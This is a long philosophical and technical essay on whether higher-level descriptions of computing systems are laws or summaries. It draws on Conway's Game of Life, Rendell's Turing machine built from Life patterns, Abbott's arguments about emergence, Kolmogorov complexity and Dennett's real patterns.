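# Levels of explanation in computing systems: when a higher-level description is a law and when it is a summary

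## Levels of description in a computing system

A level of description is a vocabulary for talking about a system, together with the regularities people can state in that vocabulary. An engineer can describe a laptop as voltages on wires, as logic gates, as machine instructions or as a spreadsheet adding up a column, and all of these descriptions fit the same hardware at the same time. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what the higher-level descriptions amount to. Some think they are shorthand for facts about the lowest level, while others think they express laws of their own. This question is easier to study in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change in discrete steps by a fixed rule. Everybody agrees on what their lowest level is, and its description fits into a few lines, whereas the lowest level of a laptop is physics, which nobody fully knows.

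The mathematician John Horton Conway devised the best-known cellular automaton, the Game of Life. Every cell in Life follows the same rule. People who work with Life explain some patterns by calling them gliders, which travel, and others by calling them computers, which compute, though neither term appears in the rule. In *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions*, the computer scientist Russ Abbott (2007) writes that gliders don't do anything, since only the rule turns cells on and off. He also writes that there are higher-level laws that nobody can derive from the rule. It is not obvious that these two claims are consistent.

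### The rule and the glider

Life runs on an infinite checkerboard. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours, four along its sides and four at its corners. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, sets out the rule in terms of survivals, deaths and births:

- A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. Otherwise it goes off.
- A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

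All cells update at once, so a cell that has just come on has no effect on its neighbours until the following step, or "tick". Here is the glider, with a # for each cell that is on:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
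```

From tick 0 to tick 1, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the bottom row go off because each has only one live neighbour. Two empty cells come on because each has exactly three live neighbours: the one at the left end of the middle row and the one just below the centre of the bottom row. The other three cells survive. Applying the same rules gives the remaining frames. At tick 2 the shape is a mirror image of the original in a diagonal line, slightly shifted. Geometers call this a glide reflection, which gives the glider its name. At tick 4 the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right, and on an otherwise empty grid the cycle repeats for ever.

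Anyone who knows where a glider is now can predict that in 4,000 ticks it will be 1,000 cells down and 1,000 across, without computing any cell states along the way. This makes it useful to talk about gliders. The worry is that nothing really moves. The cells stay put, and by tick 8 the glider occupies none of the cells it started in. *The Existence of Software* likens the glider to a pattern of light crossing a scoreboard while the bulbs stay where they are. Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Realism* compares such patterns to constellations, which people pick out because they are good at seeing patterns. It then partly withdraws the comparison by pointing out that a hurricane is a pattern of air flow, and that people do not keep the same cells over time either.

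### Turing machines

The other higher-level description in the puzzle is "computer", and its standard exact version is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1937. A Turing machine is a mathematical object, so it requires no particular material. In a common definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, it has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that scans one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A table of rules determines the next state and one action from the current state and the scanned symbol. The action is either writing a symbol or moving the head one cell left or right. The machine halts unless exactly one rule applies.

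A machine that adds one to a number needs only four rules. A block of *n* + 1 ones represents the number *n*, so 1 is "11", and the head starts on the leftmost one in state s0.

| State | Symbol scanned | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 1 | move right | s0 |
| s0 | 0 | write 1 | s1 |
| s1 | 1 | move left | s1 |
| s1 | 0 | move right | s2 |

On "11" the head moves right twice, finds a 0 and changes it to a 1. It then moves left three times, past the start of the block, moves right once and stops, because the table has no rule for s2. The tape now holds "111", which represents 2. The run takes seven steps. People have arranged Life patterns so that together they behave as a Turing machine, so the question about gliders becomes a question about computation.

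### A simpler family of automata

Life is two-dimensional and hard to analyse by hand. Many of the exact results about levels concern a smaller family, the "elementary" automata, in which the cells form a single row and each new value depends only on a cell and its two immediate neighbours. Three cells with two values each can take eight arrangements. A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each arrangement, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram, in *More Cellular Automata*, numbers them from 0 to 255 by reading the eight outputs as a number in base 2. Take rule 146:

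| Cell and its neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the middle cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is 10010010, which is 128 + 16 + 2 = 146. If the starting row has a single 1 among 0s, the cell to the left of the 1 is the middle of 001 and becomes 1, the 1 itself is the middle of 010 and becomes 0, and the cell to its right is the middle of 100 and becomes 1. The next row is 101, and the one after that is 10001. From less regular starting rows, rule 146 produces behaviour that looks random.

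### The vocabulary

A *microstate* is a complete description of a system at its lowest level. For a row of ten cells, each either 0 or 1, it is one of 1,024 possible lists of ten values. A *coarse-graining* is a map that sends many microstates to one higher-level state and so discards detail. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, group neighbouring cells into blocks and give each block a single value. One such map, for blocks of three, sends 111 to 1 and the other seven arrangements to 0. Given only a block value of 0, one cannot tell which of the seven it came from.

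Any coarse-graining guarantees *supervenience*, meaning that there is no difference at the higher level without some difference at the lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, so those supervene on the arrangement of the molecules. It need not have the same painter or price. Abbott, in *Emergence Explained*, gives an example with five bits. Whether an even number of them are on supervenes on the full list of five. If the lower-level description leaves out bit 3, supervenience fails, because 11011 and 11111 then have the same description even though four bits are on in the first and five in the second.

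Supervenience is a weak condition, though. In Life, gliders supervene on the microstate, but so does any pointless property one could define, such as whether the number of live cells is prime. On any reasonable view, reduction requires supervenience, but supervenience is not sufficient for it and does not show which higher-level properties are useful. Abbott compares relying on supervenience to describing a tapestry by listing its threads.

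*Implementation* is the relation between an abstract machine or algorithm and the lower-level system that carries it out. To implement the add-one machine, a system needs some physical or cellular arrangement to represent each tape symbol, the head's position and the current state. The system's own dynamics must then change these from one step to the next as the table requires. A clerk with pencil and paper could implement the machine, and so could a circuit of transistors. This is an example of *multiple realisability*, which means that very different lower-level arrangements can make up the same higher-level kind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's example, which Abbott quotes, is the mousetrap, which can be any mechanism that reliably gives "live mouse in, dead mouse out."

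Lastly, an *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, so that one can observe what follows. The philosopher James Woodward (2000) adds that any change in a second variable must come about entirely through the change in the first. Otherwise the experimenter may be observing side effects of the experiment. Automata allow unusually clean interventions, because the experimenter can stop the run, flip a cell and start it again. For example, turning off the centre cell of the glider's bottom row at tick 0 leaves four live cells, which become two at tick 1 and none at tick 2.

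### Measuring how much one thing reveals about another

Several tests of a higher level depend on how well one variable predicts another, and the usual measures come from Claude Shannon's information theory. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about a variable *X* before anyone looks at it. With logarithms in base 2 the answer comes out in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Suppose independent fair coin flips set the values of three neighbouring cells under rule 146. Three of the eight equally likely arrangements give a 1, so the middle cell's next value is 1 with probability 3/8. The entropy of that value is about 0.954 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit of a fair coin flip.

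*Mutual information* is the average reduction in that uncertainty from learning the value of something else. The paper *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) gives it as

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so *X* gives as much information about *Y* as *Y* gives about *X*. In the example, learning the middle cell's present value lowers the uncertainty about its next value from 0.954 to 0.906 bits on average, so the mutual information is about 0.05 bits. Either outer cell alone gives the same amount. All three together give the full 0.954 bits, because the rule is deterministic. The information from each part separately can therefore add up to much less than the information from all the parts together.

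### Four things "a genuine law" might mean

People who call a higher-level regularity a genuine law usually mean to contrast it with a summary. A summary starts from a finished record. Somebody runs the automaton, logs every microstate, and then describes the log more briefly. A law is supposed to offer something beyond that, but there are at least four candidates for the something, and a regularity can have one without another. (Philosophers also have rival theories of what a law is; the ambiguity here arises before anyone chooses among them.)

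A higher-level law holds in cases nobody has seen yet. In the Game of Life, Conway worked out what becomes of a straight row of *n* live cells for every *n* up to 20, and Gardner lists the results. Five cells turn into four blinkers (bars of three that flip between horizontal and vertical), six die out, and seven settle into a stable figure called a honey farm. The list is accurate and much shorter than the runs it describes, but you can't use it to predict what a row of 21 will do. The rule for gliders, by contrast, covers gliders that nobody has launched. A longer record would not by itself turn a summary into a law. Conway followed one five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, for 460 ticks, and it still had a few active regions. "It stays active" was a fair summary of that log, but after 1,103 ticks the pattern had become a simple oscillator with period 2, apart from six gliders travelling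 outwards.

**It holds under intervention.** Suppose an experimenter always starts two gliders at the same moment, side by side and far apart. The position of the left one then perfectly predicts the position of the right one, both in old runs and in new ones set up the same way. But if the experimenter turns off that centre cell in the left glider, that glider disappears in two ticks while the right one carries on, so the correlation can't be used to control the right glider. A finished record can't show whether a correlation can be used for control unless somebody happened to intervene while making the record. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that explanation needs generalisations that stay stable under certain changes, and in his later paper he treats this stability as a matter of degree. For example, the regularity in a glider's motion survives when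 the whole pattern is moved to another empty region, but may not survive when live cells are put in its path.

A higher-level law needs no lower-level information to predict what happens next. For a glider on an otherwise empty grid, the current position and shape (one of four) determine every later position and shape, without reference to individual cells. The number of live cells on the grid does not always determine the next count. If the count is 0, 1 or 2, it will be 0 at the next tick. If it is 3, the next count depends on the arrangement: a straight row gives 3, an L shape gives 4, three cells on a diagonal give 1, and three scattered cells give 0. A graph of the live count over a finished run is a good summary because the state of every cell is available when the graph is drawn, but the graph alone is not always enough to predict the next count.

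**Nobody can derive it from the lower level.** This is the most demanding of the four criteria, and the glider fails it. The glider's motion is predictable, persists under a fair range of interventions, and can be predicted on an empty grid without tracking individual cells. But the five frames above derive that motion from the Life rule, and anyone can check the derivation by hand. A summary fails trivially, because the record already contains everything in it. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Abbott quotes at length, expects higher-level science in general to fail too. He holds, for example, that no laws of weather are logically independent of the principles of physics. Fodor denies that the regularities of the other sciences reduce to physics in this way. Abbott points out that the two would presumably agree about supervenience, so they disagree only about derivation. Abbott's own candidate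 for an underivable law in Life is the theory of what Turing machines can and cannot compute.

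## The Turing machine built inside the Game of Life

Computability theory applies to the Game of Life only because people can build a working Turing machine out of Life patterns. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, Conway proved in 1982 that Life can contain a universal computer, and Paul Rendell built the first direct implementation of a Turing machine in April 2000. Rendell (2014) describes that machine part by part in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*. Abbott's argument depends on how those parts relate to the cells.

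### Gliders as signals

The machine's signals are mostly gliders, which come from guns. A gun is a pattern that keeps returning to its starting shape and releases a glider each time it does. Bill Gosper found the first one in November 1970, and it releases a glider every 30 ticks. A stream of gliders can carry binary data, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0.

Logic gates can be built from glider collisions, because two gliders that meet at right angles can destroy each other. In a NOT gate, a gun fires an unbroken stream of gliders across a data stream, timed so that the gliders meet. The gun's gliders get through only where the data stream has a gap, so the output is the data with every 1 and 0 swapped. In an AND gate, the gun's stream crosses two data streams, first A and then B. A glider in A removes the gun's glider before it can reach B, so any glider in B survives. If A has a gap,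 the gun's glider destroys any glider in B. What remains of stream B is therefore "A and B". Conway specified both gates in his 1982 proof.

In another collision, the kickback, a glider bounces off a second glider and goes back the way it came. Rendell also found a pattern, which he calls the fanout, that copies a stream. It has eight variants, whose output timings differ in steps of one generation. Such fine control over timing is useful because a signal travelling round a closed loop has to arrive back exactly in step.

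### The table and the tape

Rendell's first machine doubles a string of ones. Unlike the add-one machine above, it writes a symbol and moves its head in the same step.

| State | Symbol scanned | Symbol written | Head moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 | 0 | left | S2 |
| S0 | 1 | 2 | left | S1 |
| S0 | 2 | 2 | right | S0 |
| S1 | 0 | 2 | right | S0 |
| S1 | 2 | 2 | left | S1 |
| S2 | 0 | 0 | left | halt |
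| S2 | 2 | 1 | left | S2 |

The machine marks a 1 by changing it to a 2, adds another 2 at the left end of the string, and goes back for the next 1. When no 1s remain, it moves left, turning every 2 into a 1. The string 11 becomes 21, 221, 222, 2222 and finally 1111, taking 15 steps in total.

The Life version stores this table in an array of nine memory cells, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each memory cell is a large pattern with gliders circulating in a closed loop. A glider takes 240 generations to go around the loop, which has room for eight gliders and so stores eight bits: one for the head's direction, three for the symbol to write and four for the next state. A fanout sends a copy of the circulating stream towards an exit, where another stream of gliders normally blocks it.

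To look up an instruction, the machine sends one moving pattern along the row for its current state and another up the column for the scanned symbol. The two patterns collide beside the memory cell where the row and column cross, and leave a 2-by-2 block. A nearby oscillator turns the block into a glider, which opens a gap in the blocking stream so that the eight bits can come out. The bits for the next state travel round a delay loop and become the row address for the following step. If all eight bits are 0, nothing comes out to trigger another step, and the machine halts.

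The tape consists of two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the head and one for those to the right. When the head moves right, the symbol just written goes onto the left stack and the top symbol comes off the right stack. Each place on a stack holds up to three gliders, which shuttle between two parallel glider streams by repeated kickbacks. To move a symbol to the next place, the machine opens holes in these streams for the gliders to fly through.

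In 2010 Rendell extended the design into a universal Turing machine, which reads a description of another Turing machine from its tape and imitates it.

| | First machine | Universal machine |
|---|---|---|
| Area in cells | 1,700 × 1,600 | 12,690 × 12,652 |
| Generations per machine step | 11,040 | 18,960 |
| Test run | doubles two ones | doubles three ones, working from a description of a doubling machine |
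| Steps in the test run | 15 | 6,113 |
| Generations in the test run | 165,600 | 115,902,480 |

A multiplication program for the universal machine took just over a billion generations, which Rendell's laptop ran in 21 minutes. Both machines have stacks of fixed length, whereas a Turing machine's tape has no end. LifeWiki's article *Paul Rendell* dates a "fully universal" version without this limit to 2011. Rendell explains in *A Fully Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* that this version's stacks grow continuously because colliding patterns build new places at their ends.

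### Abbott's argument

Abbott agrees with the reductionist about everything that happens on the grid. He writes that a run goes the same way whether or not anybody notices the gliders in it. He calls both gliders and the Turing machine epiphenomena, meaning phenomena that people can describe without mentioning what produces them. A design for a Turing machine concerns how epiphenomena interact, so it is puzzling that the design can be correct or incorrect.

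He answers with a two-step check. Someone who wants to show that the machine works must first consider the design on its own and show that a machine built to it would simulate a Turing machine. They must then show that Life can implement the design. For Rendell's machine, the first step is to assume that each place on a stack keeps its symbol until the next push or pop, and that a row and a column together select one memory cell, and then to show that the parts go through the table correctly. The second step is to test those assumptions against the Life rule, for instance by working through a kickback generation by generation to confirm that the glider comes back. Only the second step involves Life's cells, so the first would work equally well for a machine built from electrical relays.

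The laws that Abbott regards as independent come from the first step. They are theorems about Turing machines, which hold for anything that passes that step, and mathematicians proved the central ones decades before Conway invented Life. A reductionist who will talk only about cells cannot state these theorems, a limitation Abbott calls the reductionist blind spot. In *The reductionist blind spot*, Abbott (2009) says that the key relation between levels is "implements" rather than "is composed of". Rendell's first machine, for example, has 36,500 live cells. The same number of live cells scattered at random over the same rectangle would still compose something, but they would almost certainly not implement a Turing machine.

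The second step applies the theorems to the grid. If Life implements a Turing machine, facts about Turing machines have consequences for Life cells. Inferring those consequences is *downward entailment*, which Abbott offers as a replacement for downward causation, the idea that wholes act on their own parts. Abbott's example in *Abstractions and implementations* is a wheel rolling down a hill. One can calculate the path of any molecule in the wheel from the wheel's shape and motion, although a shape cannot push a molecule.

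### Which patterns settle down

Abbott's main case starts from the halting problem, which is to find a single procedure that takes any Turing machine and any input and correctly reports whether the machine will ever halt. Anyone who had such a procedure could use it to build a contrary machine, which takes the description of a machine and checks whether that machine would halt if given its own description. The contrary machine runs for ever if that machine would halt, and halts if it wouldn't. Given its own description, the contrary machine halts if and only if it doesn't halt. This is a contradiction, so there is no such procedure.

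Suppose a procedure could determine, for any Life pattern, whether it ever settles into an unchanging state. Given a Turing machine and an input, someone could lay out the corresponding Life pattern mechanically (Rendell wrote scripts for this) and apply the procedure to it. Provided the pattern settles if and only if the machine halts, this would solve the halting problem. No procedure can do that, so no procedure can determine, for every Life pattern, whether it settles.

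Abbott says little about the "if", and Rendell's machines do not satisfy it as they stand. Their guns keep firing after the machine halts, so the pattern never becomes unchanging. The machines with fixed stacks also have only finitely many configurations, so running one long enough would show whether it halts. In the version with growing stacks, construction at the ends of the stacks continues whether or not the machine has halted.

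Conway had already proposed the missing part. Rendell relates that *Winning Ways*, the 1982 book containing Conway's proof, describes a computer that uses its gliders to destroy itself when it finishes a calculation, leaving an empty grid. Its memory has no upper limit, because it stores a number as the distance of a block from a fixed base, and the block can go as far out as necessary. If this computer halts, the grid becomes empty and stays empty. If it doesn't, the guns keep firing and the pattern keeps changing. That is the equivalence the proof needs. (In his 2006 paper Abbott also counts a repeating pattern as settled. A machine stuck in a loop would then count as settled without having halted. The builder can prevent this by adding a counter that goes up at every step, so that a run that never halts never repeats.)

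The undecidability theorem is about cells, and nobody could have established it by watching any number of runs. It limits what any program can work out about Life patterns in general, whereas people can use a glider's position to predict only what a few cells will do in one run.

### What "not derivable" could mean

Abbott makes the bolder claim that these higher-level laws cannot be derived from the Life rule. He might mean at least three things: that the rule lacks the terms needed to state them, that their proofs do not rely on the rule, or that they concern facts the rule does not determine.

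The rule doesn't mention tapes, states or halting, but these terms can be defined as arrangements of cells. The rule doesn't mention gliders either, yet people have derived how a glider moves. Rendell's design is in effect a very long definition of which arrangements of cells count as a 1 on the tape or as state S2. With that definition, "the machine has halted" becomes a statement about cells. Abbott himself allows for this when he says that no equations about cells can describe the machine's computation "unless the equations themselves model a Turing machine." They can do that, once somebody has thought of Turing machines. The machine's vocabulary is independent of the rule's, but this shows little, because any abbreviation has the same independence.

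Abbott's argument about proof is stronger. He proves undecidability in Life by way of Turing machines, and remarks that it isn't clear how hard a direct proof would be. It does not follow that the theorems can't be derived from Life. Logicians call a statement independent of some premises if it can be neither proved nor refuted from them, and in this sense the halting theorem is not independent of Life. Its proof needs only fairly elementary mathematics, which anyone who describes an infinite grid and counts generations is already using. The theorem therefore follows from a full mathematical description of Life, although the proof doesn't need Life's rule.

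Abbott anticipates this in a footnote to *Abstractions and implementations*, where he calls the Life rules "unused assumptions" and says that they therefore have no special claim on computability theory. That seems right, but it changes the claim. He has shown that the theorem does not need the rules, but not that it can't be derived from a description that includes them.

There are also two theorems here, and only one depends on the Life rule. If cells came on with four live neighbours instead of three, Rendell's machine would stop working, but the halting problem would still be unsolvable. The halting theorem is therefore independent of the Life rule, but it isn't about Life. The theorem that no procedure decides which Life patterns settle is about Life, but it depends on the rule, because the second step of Abbott's check is a derivation from that rule. Under a rule that turned every cell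 off at the next tick, all patterns would settle at once and the question would be trivial. So neither of Abbott's two laws is both about cells and independent of the Life rule.

Computability theory adds no facts about any particular run, because the rule and the starting pattern fix every cell at every generation. A person who had never heard of Turing machines could apply the rule 165,600 times and arrive at the gliders that represent 1111. Preposterous Universe's *Downward Causation* (2011), a sceptical blog post, distinguishes two things that people mean when they call higher-level behaviour truly novel. They may mean that nobody would have guessed it from the lower level, which most reductionists readily accept. Or they may mean that it is truly independent of the lower level, of which the post says "It is not even really clear what that would mean", and Rendell's machine does not make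 it clearer.

A fact can be fixed by the rule without being provable from it. For any sound set of axioms whose consequences a computer can list, some patterns never settle but the axioms cannot prove that they never settle. If the axioms could prove this for every such pattern, anyone could decide a pattern's fate by running it on one computer while another listed every proof from the axioms. Eventually the pattern would settle or the proof would appear. This is impossible because no algorithm can decide whether every pattern settles. Derivation does fail in these cases, but that gives the higher level no advantage, because axioms that include the whole theory of Turing machines still leave such cases open.

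### One stray glider

The theorems of computability theory have no exceptions, but Rendell's machine in the grid is easy to break. *The Existence of Software* distinguishes a machine's intrinsic end, when it halts, from its extrinsic end, when something from outside disrupts it, as when a stray glider destroys a blinker. In Rendell's machine, an extra glider in a memory loop could turn a 0 into a 1 and so alter the program. A glider that hit a gun could wreck it and cut off every signal that depends on it. Small differences in timing matter too. In one of the machine's switches, two crossing streams produce either a block or nothing, depending on which glider runs into the back of the other.

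The machine's table describes the cells only if they start in a carefully prepared arrangement and nothing interferes. The first machine's rectangle has 2.72 million cells, which can be arranged in 2^2,720,000 ways, and only a tiny fraction of these would work as a Turing machine.

Within that fraction, the table remains accurate under interventions that turn one state of the machine into another. Rendell's scripts program a memory cell by deleting gliders from its loop, and the machine then follows the new instruction as reliably as the old one. If an experimenter adds a third 1 to the doubling machine's tape and the stacks have enough room, the machine outputs six 1s. Most ways of flipping cells do not produce another machine state. For example, turning off a few cells inside a gun may leave a pattern for which the table gives no prediction.

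Abbott replies that implementing a level of abstraction constrains the system underneath, and that a constrained system obeys laws that the unconstrained one does not. He compares this with ice, which has the properties of a solid only within a certain range of temperatures. He also accepts that downward entailment no longer holds when the implementation breaks. If the wheel shatters on its way down the hill, we can no longer use its shape to predict where the molecules will go.

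This is a good answer to the worry about fragility, since many accepted laws hold only under certain conditions. The laws that describe ice, for example, stop applying when it melts. But the answer weakens the claim that the laws are underivable. In Life, the constraint is the starting pattern and the absence of anything that might collide with it. Given both, the rule implies that the machine will follow its table. Abbott compares the new laws to software and calls them "creative additions" to the lower-level ones. Designing the machine did take creativity, as Rendell's years of work on it show, but the cells in the finished machine still only follow the rule.

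### Is everything computable emergent?

In *Emergence Explained*, Abbott calls a phenomenon emergent over a model if people can understand it without reference to the model and its elements implement the phenomenon. Gliders and Turing machines both qualify. He says the definition covers anything computable from a state of the model or a sequence of states, and admits that this may seem too broad.

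It is too broad if the aim is to pick out laws. The earlier example of a pointless property, whether the number of live cells is prime, can be computed from the state. It therefore counts as emergent by the same criterion as the Turing machine, although it yields no useful theory. Abbott accepts cases of this kind, such as an object's mass and centre of gravity.

A more serious problem is that the definition can attribute the observer's calculations to the grid. Anyone with a computer can work out from the doubling machine's starting pattern that the answer will be 1111. Because the answer is computable from the state at generation 0, the definition implies that it has emerged before the machine has run. Unlike an arbitrary computable property, the Turing machine has an implementation in which the grid's own changes carry each of the machine's states into the next. Abbott's second condition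 seems to require this, but the phrase "anything computable" removes the requirement.

In the later paper, Abbott accepts that everything except the fundamental particles of physics is emergent, and writes, "If that trivializes the notion of emergence, so be it." He suggests retiring the word and speaking only of implementing abstractions. Others prefer a narrower definition. Cosma Shalizi, whom Abbott cites, requires that the higher-level variables be easier to predict than the lower-level ones, as measured by information theory. A glider alone on an empty grid would easily meet this requirement, but whether the number of live cells is prime probably would not.

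## Compression and entropy as tests of a higher level

Knowing a glider's position makes the grid easier to describe, whereas knowing that the number of live cells is prime hardly helps. Some philosophers base a test on this difference, counting a higher-level pattern as real if describing the system in terms of that pattern takes fewer bits than listing every cell. Abbott uses a similar idea to argue that levels of abstraction are real. The test is attractive because mathematicians already have an exact measure of how short a description can be.

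### Description length

The *description length* of some data is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. It is usually called Kolmogorov complexity, though Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin each proposed it independently in the 1960s. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, compare two strings of a million binary digits. One records tosses of a fair coin, and no description of it is much shorter than a list of its digits. The other repeats 01 throughout, so a short program can produce it by printing "01" half a million times. Chaitin calls a string random if no program much shorter than the string prints it.

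The length depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which a single character prints those coin tosses. But any general-purpose language can run programs from another language by using a translator of fixed length. The translator for that invented language would have to contain all million tosses. Switching languages therefore changes description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data are.

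No program can calculate description length for every string. Confirming that a string has no shorter program would require knowing which of the shorter candidates halt, which runs into the halting problem. In practice, people settle for an upper bound. They choose a model and add the bits needed to state it to the bits needed to correct its errors. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit per error and nothing for the word "repeat". Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits for the model and 10 for the errors. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 + 2 = 10 bits in all, and copying the string out takes 16, so the lowest bound from these three models is 10 bits. The bound depends on which models people have tried, since the string is exactly "01101110" twice and that model takes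 only 8 bits.

### Dennett's bar codes

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used printed dots to explore in what sense beliefs exist. He made six frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so that five black bars appear. His program then added different amounts of pseudo-random noise to the frames. Frames A and C have 25% noise, D has almost none, and F has so much that nobody can see any bars.

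Sending a frame dot by dot, as a "bit map", takes 900 bits. Frame D has a shorter description, which gives the bar code and then lists the exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description. If you wrote one of the noisier frames in hexadecimal, for example, readers would probably see no pattern in it, but the pattern would still be there.

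He gives no figures for the cost of the exceptions. They are easy to work out if the noise flips each dot independently with probability *p*. The best code for the flips then takes, on average,

$$900\,\bigl[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

bits, which is the entropy of the noise.

| Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits to list them by number | Bits with the best code | Bits saved out of 900 |
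|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 0 |

Identifying one of 900 dots takes 10 bits, so at 10% noise a list of the exceptions is no shorter than the bit map. At 25% noise, the list is two and a half times as long as the bit map, but a better code, which uses the fact that wrong dots are rarer than right ones, still saves 170 bits.

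Those 170 bits are a saving only if the bar code itself can be stated in fewer bits. One Python program that prints the clean bars has 34 characters, or 272 bits at eight bits per character. With that program, the description of frame A comes to 1,002 bits, which is longer than the bit map. Two people who had already agreed on a short word for the bar code could use a description shorter than the bit map. So for a single frame this small, the choice of language can decide whether the pattern is real. With a hundred times as many dots, the saving would be about 17,000 bits and the program hardly any longer, so the choice would no longer matter. Dennett addresses the extreme case, in which the sender just transmits the letter "A". A system that could name every possible 900-dot frame would need names 900 bits long.

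People don't always want an exact copy. For some purposes, the description "bar code with 25% noise" is enough, and under it A and C show the same pattern even though their individual dots differ. For other purposes, just "bar code" is enough.

### Gliders, chess players and beliefs

Dennett next applies the idea to Life. Generalisations about gliders, he notes, need qualifications such as "usually" or "provided nothing encroaches". He then imagines a universal Turing machine in Life playing chess against itself. The writer William Poundstone had calculated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a machine would need about 10¹³ cells, which at a millimetre per cell would fill a screen three kilometres across. (Rendell's universal machine, which cannot reproduce itself, later needed only about 160 million.)

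An observer could predict this pattern by calculating every cell. Following the gliders would take less work, following the Turing machine's symbols and states would take less still, and asking what a good chess player would do would take the least. These shortcuts can give wrong predictions, because the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine. But a person can think of White's best move in a moment, while the full calculation covers trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of generations.

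People predict each other in the same way. Anyone can foresee that you will duck if someone throws a brick at you, but nobody could do it by tracing photons and neurotransmitters. On Dennett's view, beliefs are real because talk of beliefs picks out a pattern in behaviour that supports such predictions. Fodor also requires matching structures in the brain that produce the behaviour, much as a clean bar code lies behind the noisy frames. In reply, Dennett made a second set of frames by starting with blurred clusters of dots, repeatedly picking groups of three at random, and giving all three dots the majority's colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges eventually appeared, although the process had never contained a clean bar code. He thinks it can be reasonable to call both sets "bar code" even if one knows that their origins differ. That is sensible for predicting the dots, but anyone who wants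 to change them needs to know the origin, because switching off the noise gives perfect bars only in the original program.

### Two patterns in the same data

Jones and Brown, two characters in Dennett's paper, bet on the next dot. Jones uses the bar code and allows for a high error rate. Brown has found regularity in what Jones regards as noise, so his rule is more complicated but wrong only 5% of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that his own rule is quick to use and is making him just as rich. Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for saying that one is right and the other wrong.

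Counting bits gives a partial answer. If Jones's error rate is 25%, listing his exceptions takes 730 bits per frame, while listing Brown's takes 258. Brown therefore has the better description for exact copying if the extra part of his rule takes fewer than 472 bits to state. The count does not include the time Brown spends calculating, which was Jones's complaint.

Both patterns also show up on a single curve, Kolmogorov's structure function. The horizontal axis is the number of bits a model may use, and the height is the number of bits still needed to pick out the actual frame from all the frames that fit the best model of that size. The curve starts at 900 bits with hardly any model, drops to about 730 when the model has enough bits to describe "bar code with 25% noise", and drops to about 258 when it has enough to describe Brown's rule. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach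 to Emergence*, treat several such drops as the hallmark of emergence. On that proposal, Jones and Brown have found two different levels, so their descriptions don't conflict.

The disagreement is harder to dissolve when the data are about a person. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown have each worked out what Ella believes and wants. Their accounts mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett holds that both accounts could be compact and reliable in the long run, and that there might be no deeper fact about which describes her real beliefs. He accepts that someone with enough detail about what was going on inside her might have predicted the act, but that person would no longer be predicting from beliefs.

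McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, goes much further and argues that if any pattern in a dataset is real, all of them are. Any dataset is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder, and scientists often use several such splits at once. In measurements of sea level, oceanographers find a bulge caused by the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and local variations due to tides, currents and wind. McAllister argues that nobody has a way to separate the patterns that correspond to structures in the world from the ones that don't. His conclusion seems too strong, because compression excludes most splits. If you set each of 900 dots by tossing a coin and call the result the pattern in frame A, the remainder is random too, and the two together take about 1,800 bits. But several splits may save bits, and then compression gives no reason to treat just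 one of them as real.

### Entropy and single states

Abbott writes that levels of abstraction are "objectively real" and have "observably reduced entropy". He supports this by pointing out that people can describe Game of Life patterns and organisms much more compactly than by listing cells or particles, but he offers no calculation. His argument is about description length, which is a property of a single state, whereas entropy is a property of an ensemble, meaning a set of possible states with a probability for each.

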